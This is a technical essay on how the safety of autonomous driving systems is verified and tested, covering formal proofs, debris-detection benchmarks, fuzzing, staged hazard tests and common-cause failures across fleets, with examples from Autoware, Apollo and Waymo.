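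JAIST's *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware* (2025) reports that one major cause of the failures was Autoware's prediction that other vehicles would change lanes slowly, which made it brake too late when they moved quickly. Autoware also generally did better with lidar alone than with lidar and cameras together, and the researchers suspect that errors from the camera's neural network were responsible. A proof about the planner would not have corrected either problem, because both affect the information the planner receives.

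The JAIST group then tried adding a simple safeguard, or *shield*, to Autoware. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026), they simulated oncoming vehicles that made U-turns or swerved into the car's path, again choosing only cases in which the careful driver could avoid a collision by braking. They tested a newer version of Autoware, with and without the shield, and six end-to-end systems. Of the 426 drives, 176 ended in a collision.

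The shield calculates the time until the car would hit each detected object, and triggers emergency braking if that time is less than two seconds. In the U-turn tests with the car one lane over from the centre of the road, at 20 to 40 kilometres an hour, Autoware crashed in nine of 30 drives without the shield and in none with it. In the swerve tests, the shield reduced collisions to three.

The same rule would not be enough on a freeway. At 65 miles an hour, the car is 58 metres from a stationary object two seconds before reaching it. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 70 metres to stop, so it would hit the object at about 27 miles an hour even if it braked without delay. Trying to prove the rule safe would reveal this immediately, and engineers could correct it by making the threshold depend on speed. But the shield takes its list of objects from Autoware's perception software, so no threshold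 would make it brake for a ramp that is missing from the list.

### What tools can prove about a detector

Most proofs about image-recognition networks concern *robustness*. An engineer takes one image and proves that the network's answer stays the same under every small change of a given kind, such as making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. This helps protect against sensor noise, but the proof covers only images very close to the chosen one. A photograph of the same object from another angle is too different to be covered.

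A detector can also be robust and still be wrong. The ramp scores 0.2, well below the 0.5 that the program requires. A tool might be able to prove that the score stays below 0.5 under every small change, which would show that the detector misses the ramp in all of those cases.

Verification tools compete every year at VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the networks that researchers submitted as test problems. The next round was due in July 2026, according to VNN-COMP (2026). These are some of the 2025 problems:

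| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that vary | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Advice meets set safety rules |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Sign keeps its label |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Estimated distance is close to the true one |
| General image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | Image keeps its label |

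A tool may attempt a proof at these sizes, but it can run out of time without proving anything. In the traffic-sign problems, for example, a tool has at most eight minutes for each proof, and the researchers who proposed the problems chose only three images for each network. The tools can also have bugs. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and one set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to detect false proofs.

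Researchers often simplify a network to make it easier to verify. One set of verification problems uses two small vision transformers, a type of image network, with only two or three layers. These networks label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof that they are consistent would give little reason to trust them.

The 2025 competition also included a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. The tool must prove that the detector still finds an object after small changes to the picture, which is close to what a car needs. But the pictures are only 52 by 52 pixels. If one covered a 60-degree view, a ramp 15 centimetres high and 90 metres away would be less than a tenth of a pixel high. A car that needs 90 metres to stop would need a far more detailed picture and a network large enough to process it.

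Faster computers and better tools may close the gap in size, but a proof also needs a specification. Researchers can write one for traffic maneuvers such as lane changes, which can be described by positions and speeds. Japan's National Institute of Informatics, NII (2024), wrote 24 hazardous situations from the standard ISO 34502 as logical formulas and used an interactive tool to check that each formula captured the intended meaning. Nobody has written a comparable formula that separates all images of dangerous debris from those of harmless bags, shadows and tar. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume comprehensive requirements, which AI-based perception does not have.

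The generated pictures in the table are one way around this problem. A second network draws a vehicle at a distance the engineer chooses, so the correct distance is known for every picture, and the tool tries to prove that the estimate is always close to it. Engineers could do the same with a network that draws ramps and tyres. The proof would cover every picture that network could draw within the chosen range, but real debris might look different from the pictures, and somebody would still have to think of including unusual objects such as the chicken coop.

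### Whether a small proved core is enough

Many engineers would therefore prove a small part of the system and test the rest. For the small part, Koopman and Wagner propose a conventional monitor, and Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple subsystem. A monitor that checks distances and applies the brakes could be about as small as seL4, and it could stay the same while the company retrains its networks. A proof would also give an assessor some of the prior confidence that reduces the number of test miles needed.

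The objection is that such a core depends on the list of objects, and detection is the step most likely to miss the ramp. If nine out of ten debris collisions began with a missed detection, proving planning and control correct would prevent at most one in ten. A company could also mislead the public by advertising its car as "mathematically proven safe" without saying that the proof assumes detection works.

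A core is still worth having because it can rule out some failures completely, and the JAIST results show that collisions happen even when the other vehicle is in plain view. For debris, its value depends on what it does when the sensor data is uncertain. Designers could reverse the usual rule and let the car keep its speed only while the sensors confirm that the road ahead is clear. The core would no longer need to recognise a ramp, but it would need a reliable measurement showing that the road is clear for at least 90 metres ahead, and the car would brake for every shadow or patch of wet asphalt that prevented this.

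## Experiments that search for faults and test debris detection

Engineers can prove that a car will brake for every object its software has detected, but they need experiments to find out whether the software will detect debris such as a ramp in time. Some experiments test detectors on pictures and lidar scans of real objects. Others run the complete driving software in a simulator or on a test track to find situations in which it fails.

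### The ramp from 86 metres away

A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers 31 metres a second. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², it travels about 16 metres before braking and another 70 before stopping, so it has to detect the ramp from at least 86 metres away. At that distance, the ramp's raised end, which is 15 centimetres high, spans about 0.1 degrees, roughly the thickness of a small coin held at arm's length.

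*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck with sensors chosen for long-range detection on highways. Its camera has 2,168 rows of pixels covering 28.9 degrees, or 75 rows per degree. In its images, a ramp lying across the lane would be about 97 pixels wide and seven or eight pixels high at its raised end. Because the ramp tapers to nothing at the other end, it would cover about 360 of the camera's 8.3 million pixels.

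The detector may get much less detail than that. Ghilotti and colleagues shrank their images threefold because full-size ones needed too much computing for the camera-based models they tested. If that applies to both height and width, the ramp would be two or three pixels high and cover about 40 pixels. Another model represents the surroundings as an overhead grid with cells 1.25 metres wide, so the ramp would occupy one or two cells. The researchers found that coarse grids can erase small debris and lost cargo.

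The truck's long-range lidar scans about 100 lines over 30 degrees, or one every 0.3 degrees. At 86 metres, neighbouring lines are 45 centimetres apart, so about two scans in three would miss the raised end. Every scan would detect it only within about 29 metres. A car that first detected the ramp at that distance would still hit it at 63 miles an hour.

This calculation assumes a single lidar with evenly spaced lines. The truck carries seven long-range lidars, which could fill some of each other's gaps, and a lidar that scans ten times a second has many chances to detect an object as the truck approaches it.

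The sensors also differ in what they measure. A camera gives the finest detail and records colour, which can help tell a tyre from a patch of tar, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Lidar does measure distance and, as Tang and colleagues point out, copes better than cameras with shadows and bright sunlight. If enough lidar points land on the ramp, they can show that something rises above the road, even if the software cannot identify it.

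Radar works in fog and darkness, but ordinary car radar is poor at measuring height, so a steel ramp can look much like a manhole cover. Wood and rubber reflect radio waves weakly. Measuring speed doesn't help radar distinguish the ramp from the road around it, because both approach the car at the same speed.

### Pictures of unexpected objects

An ordinary image network assigns each part of an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as road, car or pedestrian, and it can do so with high confidence even when an object fits none of them. Researchers have therefore developed *anomaly detectors*, which score each pixel by how unlikely it is to belong to a familiar class.

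Much of the testing goes back to *Lost and Found* (2016), which introduced a dataset of more than 2,000 labelled frames, taken by a pair of cameras, of small objects on the road. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the dataset contains 42 types of object, filmed around Stuttgart in places such as housing areas, car parks and industrial areas.

The original detector compared the two cameras' views to find points that rose above the road, so it didn't have to recognise the object. Some methods in that experiment raised extra false alarms when the distance measurements were noisy. A later detector, in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), combined this geometric method with a neural network that used objects' appearance.

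Another benchmark, Fishyscapes, reuses some of the Lost and Found pictures with corrected labels and adds street scenes with objects pasted in. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) wanted more variety and used only real photographs in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. They collected 100 pictures from the web that show animals, odd vehicles and other anomalies anywhere in the scene. For a separate test of road obstacles, they used 327 photographs of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany. They keep the correct answers private, so developers must submit their detectors' output for scoring.

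The usual pixel score is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the pixels that belong to unexpected objects. On the obstacle photographs, the best of the 11 methods that Chan and colleagues tested flagged only 0.8% of ordinary pixels.

The results look much worse when counted by object. The photographs contain 388 obstacles, and in the table an obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged area is more than a quarter of their combined area.

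| Method | Obstacles missed | Share missed | False detections | False detections per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 136 | 35% | 151 | 0.5 |
| SynBoost | 133 | 34% | 352 | 1.1 |
| Road inpainting | 79 | 20% | 580 | 1.8 |
| Embedding density | 145 | 37% | 10,972 | 34 |

Maximized entropy, the method with the excellent pixel score, missed more than a third of the obstacles. This is partly because large obstacles contain most of the pixels, so a method can flag nearly all the pixels and still miss many small obstacles. Chan and colleagues also used a different threshold for the object count, chosen to balance misses against false detections. Road inpainting, which compares each patch of road with a computer's reconstruction of how it would look empty, missed far fewer obstacles but made almost four times as many false detections.

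### Scores since 2025

Pixel scores have improved a great deal since then. On the real photographs in Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.06% at the same 95% setting, compared with 2.52% for the 2023 method it builds on. On the truck's camera, 0.06% would still be about 5,000 pixels, enough to form 14 false objects the size of the distant ramp. But false pixels often cluster around the outlines of real objects, where they do little harm.

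It is hard to tell which method now leads. Papers often compare *average precision*, which summarises the share of flagged pixels that are correct as the threshold for flagging changes. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.5 out of 100 on the real Fishyscapes photographs, up from 46.0 for the method it builds on. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.0 and lists this as the highest of all methods, though *OoDDINO* had reported 93.1 a year earlier. These scores may not be comparable, because Fishyscapes has both public and hidden photographs and the 69.5 is for the public ones.

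Scores based on counting objects have improved too. Chan and colleagues combine misses and false detections into one score. The best method in 2021 got 54.2 out of 100 for road obstacles. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* gives 69.8 for a later method, Mask2Anomaly, and reports further gains with its own method. If misses and false detections were equally common, a score of 70 would mean that 30% of the obstacles were counted as missed, including some that the detector found but outlined badly.

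Results with lidar are much weaker. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 70 sequences with a 128-line lidar and eight cameras. In 68 of them, the team had placed objects such as a chair or a computer monitor on quiet roads. They adapted five existing methods to lidar data and tested them on objects within 50 metres that returned at least five lidar points.

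The methods found between 2% and 26% of the objects. The one that found 26% raised so many false alarms that only about one in 90 of its detections was real (calculated from its scores). Another method found 17%, and about one in 13 of its detections was real. These were first attempts with methods designed for camera images, so specialised lidar software should do better.

A miss in this test is not always dangerous. In one scan, the software labelled a chair as a vehicle, which counted as a miss, but a car would presumably still avoid the chair. Even finding every object within 50 metres would not be enough on a freeway. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour that first noticed the ramp 50 metres away would hit it at about 50 miles an hour.

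### Missing debris or braking for nothing

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Debris is so rare that even a very accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a car meets a dangerous object once every 10,000 miles. At 60 miles an hour and ten images a second, it processes six million images between objects. If the detector raises a false alarm on one image in a million, the car gets six false alarms for every real object.

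The software can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. A patch of glare may disappear in the next image, while a ramp stays where it is and grows larger. But at 70 miles an hour, the car travels three metres between images. If the software waits half a second for five more images, it has to first detect the ramp at 102 metres instead of 86. At 102 metres, the ramp's raised end is only about six pixels high. Waiting takes longer with a lidar that hits the ramp in one scan out of three, because three hits would take nine scans on average, during which the car would travel 28 metres.

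Another option is for the car to slow down a little when it first detects possible debris. Slowing from 70 to 60 miles an hour cuts the stopping distance from 86 metres to 65. If the alarm is false, gentle braking usually at most annoys the driver behind.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) usually penalises an unsafe path twice as much as needless braking. The team at Waymo collected 4,021 clips of rare situations, including scenes with furniture, large boxes and metal debris. Human raters scored possible paths for the car out of ten. They deducted two points if a path was unsafe, illegal or too slow to react, and one point if it involved needless braking or was inefficient, but they could deduct more for serious mistakes.

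These figures are for clips that contain something difficult. In a case study of 6.4 million miles of driving, only about 0.03% of the distance met Waymo's criteria for rare situations, and debris was one of several categories. A developer also has to know how often a car would brake unnecessarily during the other 99.97%, and cannot measure this from difficult clips.

The clips may also leave out some of the hardest debris. Xu and colleagues found candidates partly from labels that Waymo's software had produced automatically. If that software overlooked a ramp, the search could have overlooked it too. They also searched with Google's Gemini model and had people review the results, but the reviewers could only reject clips, so they couldn't add any that the search had missed.

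### Searching for failures automatically

Benchmarks test whether software can detect an object, but the planner can still make a mistake with an object that has been detected. Researchers look for failures anywhere in the system by *fuzzing*, which means running a program with many altered inputs until it fails. DriveFuzz, which found 17 new bugs in Autoware, alters whole driving situations.

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveFuzz, which starts with a route on a simulated map. It adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch and tries many variations in position, speed and weather. A drive counts as a failure if the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for more than 60 seconds without good reason.

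Most variations cause no failure, so DriveFuzz also measures how badly the car drove. It counts episodes of hard braking, hard acceleration, hard turning and skidding, and adds a penalty for getting close to other road users. It then keeps the variation with the worst driving and adds something new to it. For example, if a parked vehicle forces the car to brake hard and stop just short of it, the next round might add a slippery patch to that scene.

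The search found 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Besides the 17 in Autoware, 13 were in a simpler driving program and three were in the simulator. When Kim and colleagues published their results, the developers had confirmed ten of the 34.

One of the Autoware bugs would be a serious problem for a car approaching the ramp, because the code that combines camera and lidar data missed objects lower than about 50 centimetres, whatever their colour and in any weather. At the bottom of a steep hill, another bug made the software mistake the level road ahead for an obstacle, so the car stopped and stayed there.

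DriveFuzz would not count every needless stop as a failure. If the car braked hard for a plastic bag and drove on ten seconds later, the drive would only get a worse score. The tool also limited other vehicles to 20 miles an hour, so its results provide little evidence about freeway traffic.

A search can find only the kinds of failure that its designers allow for. AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool, changes the movements of two nearby vehicles and looks for collisions between vehicles. Kim and colleagues concluded from its code that it would miss 26 of their 34 bugs, including the one involving low objects. SafePlanner's results with Apollo show that automatic searches still find faults, but its scenarios contained no debris either.

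### Testing without an answer key

A simulator can detect collisions automatically because it stores the position of every object. A recorded lidar scan doesn't include these positions, so people have to label the objects by hand, which takes hours for one sequence. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this work by comparing two runs of the same software. The tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the result, then checks whether the result gets worse.

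Researchers tested Apollo's lidar perception this way in 2018. They took recorded scans, most with more than 100,000 points, and added a few random points outside the area where the car could drive. Such points might come from dust, insects or sensor noise. Apollo should still have found all the objects in the drivable area, so the researchers counted a failure whenever it found fewer than before.

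The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of scans for each number of added points. Apollo found fewer objects in 2.7% of the pairs with ten added points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000. In one scan, adding ten points made Apollo miss a pedestrian it had previously detected. Apollo's developers confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on altered examples.

The test could miss an error when one object disappeared and a false one appeared, because the total stayed the same. But it left out Apollo's tracking stage, which follows objects from scan to scan and might have kept the pedestrian on the list. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often a car would have lost sight of people. They also describe an old version of Apollo, which has changed since 2018.

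The main weakness of metamorphic testing for debris is that software passes if it makes the same mistake before and after the scan is changed. Apollo would pass, for example, if it missed the ramp both times. A tester could instead add points in the shape of a ramp to a scan of an empty road and check that Apollo detects a new object. This would reveal a missed ramp, provided the added points resembled those from a real one.

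### Staged hazards

On a test track, the car's sensors detect light and laser pulses reflected from real objects. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) describes a team that invented strange situations and acted them out. In one test, people came out of a roadside portable toilet, sometimes slowly and sometimes with a leap, while the team varied the car's position, distance and speed. Engineers then simulated hundreds or thousands of variations, such as a taller pedestrian or one who ran out at a different angle.

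Waymo's post is more than ten years old. It is good evidence that the company looked for unusual failures early on, but it does not report how often the cars passed the tests or describe a test with debris.

An outside tester could estimate quite quickly how often a car hits staged debris. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the car hits the staged objects less than 1% of the time. At ten minutes a run, this would take 50 hours. A car that met debris once every 10,000 miles would have to drive three million miles to encounter as many objects on public roads. The tester should also include harmless things such as plastic bags and shadows, because otherwise a car that braked for everything would pass.

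The result would apply only to objects and conditions like those on the track. Speed is one practical difficulty. When Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on public roads, they kept the car to 50 kilometres an hour and had spotters watch for traffic so that someone could remove the object if another vehicle came. A human drove the car while they recorded data, so the recordings show how debris appears in sensor data but not whether a self-driving car would avoid it.

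### How closely test debris resembles real debris

Simulation removes the danger and most of the cost of testing, but simulated debris may not produce realistic sensor readings. A real lidar pulse may reflect strongly off a clean steel ramp or weakly off a muddy one, and only part of the pulse may hit the ramp's edge. If the simulator returns a neat set of points from every ramp, ramps will be easier to detect than on the road. Nekrasov and colleagues say that existing simulated datasets lack realistic sensor models and object sizes, and Chan and colleagues consider synthetic street images unrepresentative of real situations.

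Testing only on pasted objects can lead developers to choose a method that does worse on real ones. Fishyscapes includes both kinds of object. In *OoDDINO*'s comparison, a 2022 method called PEBAL had an average precision of 92.1 on the pasted objects, while DenseHybrid, another method from that year, had 76.2. On the real objects, PEBAL got 58.8 and DenseHybrid got 69.8.

The simulator can also have bugs. In one of DriveFuzz's tests, the car left its path in a left turn and hit a building. Autoware had sent commands to steer harder and harder to the left, but the simulator did not apply them properly. Kim and colleagues discovered this only by examining the recorded commands after the crash. Simulator bugs that prevent a crash are harder to notice, because nobody investigates a drive in which the car seems to have avoided a collision.

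Even perfectly realistic tests may use the wrong objects. Researchers usually choose objects for anomaly benchmarks because they are missing from the training data, not because they often fall off vehicles. Vehicle parts such as tyres were the most common debris in the Michigan police reports, but a detector that does well on stuffed toys and sleighs could still miss a strip of truck tyre.

Developers could choose test objects in proportion to the police reports, but the reports cover only debris that contributed to a crash. Recording debris on ordinary drives would give a fairer sample, but this is slow. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded several hours of normal driving and got only two sequences for their dataset, one of which shows a bucket on a highway. Chan and colleagues warn that developers cannot use their benchmark to certify a system for real roads, partly because it is far from covering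 every possible type of object.

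## Why one fault can fail the same way in every car

Every car in a fleet runs the same code with the same network weights, so similar sensor data leads to similar results. If the software in one car misses a steel ramp on a test track, the others will probably miss it too. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several units fail because of a shared fault or trigger.

Human drivers don't all make the same mistake in the same place. One driver may be adjusting the radio when the ramp comes into view, while the driver behind is watching the road. But people share some weaknesses, such as poor vision in fog, so their errors aren't completely independent.

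Cars with the same software don't always fail together, because they never receive exactly the same data. Suppose differences in light, angle and dirt on the lens typically shift the detector's score for an object by about 0.05. The ramp's average score is 0.2 and the program requires 0.5, so practically every car will miss it. If another object has an average score of 0.48, a car will miss it in about two images out of three.

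Programs that run in parallel may also finish in a different order on each trip, so a timing error might delete the ramp from one car's object list but not another's. A fleet may include several generations of sensors and computers, and some cars still run the old software while an update is being rolled out.

### The same average, a wider spread

If a fleet encounters the same type of ramp 1,000 times in a year, and each encounter independently has a 1% chance of a miss, the expected number of misses is 10. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. In most years, the fleet would have between 7 and 13 misses.

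Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared software misses this ramp every time. The expected number of misses is still 10, because 1% of 1,000 is 10, but the fleet will have either none or 1,000.

Real debris falls somewhere in between, because a fleet meets many kinds of object. The middle row of this table assumes that the fleet meets 100 kinds, ten times each. For each kind, there is a separate 1% chance that the software always misses it.

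| Source of the misses in 1,000 encounters | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Chance of no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% chance each time | 10 | 3 | 0.004% |
| 100 kinds of object, 1% chance for each kind | 10 | 10 | 37% |
| One kind of object, 1% chance for all encounters | 10 | 99 | 99% |

The variety of debris therefore gives some protection against a very bad year, but only if the software has a separate problem with each kind of object. The filter that deletes everything stationary below 20 centimetres would remove ramps, ladders and tyre treads alike, so the last row would apply to low debris.

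An all-or-nothing fault is easier to find than a random one if somebody thinks of the right test. One run with the ramp would reveal it, while ruling out a random 1% chance of a miss takes about 300 clean runs. But if the tests don't include a ramp, the developers could drive for years without seeing the fault.

### Two collisions with one pickup truck

Two of Waymo's driverless cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while improperly driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the traffic lane on the right. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit it with its front left corner.

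The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later another Waymo car came up behind the pickup and hit it too. Both cars were moving only a little faster than the truck. Neither had a passenger, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

A towed vehicle normally lines up behind the one pulling it, but this pickup stayed crooked because its rearmost axle had a large steering angle. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to this lasting misalignment, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo did not say what the software had predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move off in the direction it was pointing and clear the lane.

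Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, but that is separate from how reliably its cars handle them. If each car independently had a 1% chance of hitting the pickup, the chance of two given cars both hitting it would be 1 in 10,000. Two collisions are a small sample, and other Waymo cars may have passed the truck safely, but a shared fault is a much better explanation than bad luck.

On the recall form, manufacturers also estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. In a recall for badly made bolts, a manufacturer might estimate 1%. Waymo entered 100% for 444 vehicles. It entered 100% again in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles that might fail to avoid poles.

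A ramp in the road could cause the same sequence. It would stay in the lane until somebody removed it, and on a busy freeway several cars from one fleet might reach it within minutes.

### The power cut in San Francisco

In Phoenix, the cars hit the pickup one after the other, but on 20 December 2025 a single event affected hundreds of Waymo's cars at once. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told state regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

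Waymo designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to arrive much faster than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

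The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The Voice of San Francisco points out that some cars stopped more than once, so the number of cars involved was smaller. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to retrieve the car in fewer than 64 cases.

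Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. An example with invented figures shows how a backlog can build up. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes two minutes, so they can answer 35 a minute. If 800 cars each need help after every 25 minutes of driving, about 30 requests arrive each minute and the cars rarely wait long. If they need help after every ten minutes, the queue grows until about 450 cars are stopped at a time, each for about 13 minutes.

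The delays also affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city acknowledges that the effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut, but it also thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

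Asking for help at a confusing intersection is sensible for a single car, and Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages. But the designers had not planned for hundreds of cars asking at once, so the specification did not cover the behavior of the fleet as a whole. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, describes another fleet-level effect in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: some robotaxis were blocking others, so getting one moving could require moving another first. He suggests that this may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

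Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by then. The rule of three treats every mile as a separate trial, but miles on ordinary days provide little evidence about an event that affects the whole fleet at once. For this reason, Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules to ensure backup remote assistance in a catastrophe. Driverless cars stopped in San Francisco's traffic lanes again on 4 July 2026, during a fireworks show, and city shuttles got stuck in the gridlock, according to a letter from the mayor quoted by KQED.

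Shared software also limits a regulator's choices. A state can suspend one dangerous driver's licence without affecting other drivers, but the same precaution with a fleet applies to every car. For example, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

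### Writing the program several times

Engineers have long protected machines against worn or broken parts by installing spares, which works well because physical parts tend to wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy may not help as much with mistakes in software design. A car with two computers can survive a broken chip, but if both run the same program, both will miss the same debris.

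*N-version programming* is meant to give software the same protection. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then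 ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the chance of this happening even once in the experiment would have been less than one in a trillion.

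A later comparison by Knight and Leveson gives average failure rates for their experiment and one led by NASA. The middle column below is calculated from the rate for one version, assuming that versions fail independently.

| Failures per million inputs | One version | Three versions, if independent | Three versions, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' programs (27 versions) | 700 | 1.5 | 40 |
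| NASA-led experiment (20 versions) | 6,000 | 110 | 200 |

In the students' experiment, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the failures had been independent, voting would have cut it by a factor of nearly 500.

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They said Knight and Leveson had studied students working through a casual development process, and 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. In their own six-version project, they had removed 82 faults during development and found only one identical pair.

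Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA project counted identical faults but did not test whether the versions failed on the same inputs. In the students' programs, quite different faults in unrelated parts of the code caused failures on the same input. The 200 tests were only a final check after the students' own testing, and the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The NASA-led team used a method close to UCLA's and also found that the versions did not fail independently.

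The reply is convincing about independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested, but it doesn't settle how much a car company would gain from using several versions. The observed rate was about 27 times the rate expected under independence for the students' programs, but only about twice for NASA's. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft require.

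For missed debris, the specification is a bigger problem. If it requires every team to ignore stationary objects below 20 centimetres, all the versions will ignore the ramp and voting won't catch the error. Neural networks trained on the same recordings will probably all lack examples of loading ramps. Voting is also awkward for planning, because there is often more than one right answer. If one version plans to pass the ramp on the left and another on the right, a compromise would send the car straight over it.

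Cost used to be a strong objection to writing several versions of a program, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But versions written by one model could easily share mistakes, just as students working separately made similar ones. Somebody would have to repeat Knight and Leveson's test on these versions to find out.

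### Sensors that fail for different reasons

Using different kinds of sensors is more promising, because lidar can still measure the height of a grey ramp that blends into the road in a camera image.

Even so, a developer can't just multiply the sensors' error rates. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same object once in 10,000. But suppose that nine objects in ten are easy and neither sensor misses them, while each independently misses a tenth of the hard ones. Each still misses 1% of all objects, but both sensors miss one in 100 of the hard objects, or one in 1,000 of all objects. That is ten times the independent rate, only because the same objects are hard for both. Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers also find the same parts of a problem hard, and when they asked the students which parts were hardest,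 the answers were surprisingly alike.

The camera and lidar would fail together less often than independent sensors if the objects that were hard for the camera were easy for the lidar. A flat patch of tar and a plywood sheet painted like the road might be such objects. The ramp at 86 metres is not, because distance makes it hard for both sensors.

How the software combines the sensors' data matters just as much. If it counts an object as real when either sensor detects one, it misses less debris but has the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to detect the object makes the car brake less often for shadows, but the car then drives into anything that one of them misses. The code that combines the data can also have a bug, like the one that made Autoware miss low objects. Every car running that version would have had the bug, however many sensors it carried.

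### A simple checker and a second channel

Another approach is to add a simple checker that can brake, such as the monitor Koopman and Wagner recommend. It would catch debris the driving software had missed only if it didn't rely on that software's list of objects. With its own lidar, it could brake for any cluster of points more than ten centimetres above the road without having to recognise a ramp.

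Such a checker might act late, because the lidar from the previous section would detect the ramp in every scan only once the car was within about 29 metres of it. Braking from that distance would still reduce the force of the impact.

But every car would have the same checker, so a fault in it could also affect the whole fleet. A stop that is safe for one car can be dangerous when hundreds of cars make it at once. If the lidar registered spray from a wet road as debris, a rainstorm could stop much of a fleet on the freeway. A milder version of this problem occurred on city streets in San Francisco, when hundreds of cars took the same precaution.

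In 2012, Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby published a way to work out how much safety an assessor can claim for two such channels. They multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. The assessor can't multiply the two channels' failure rates, because the same difficult object may cause both to fail.

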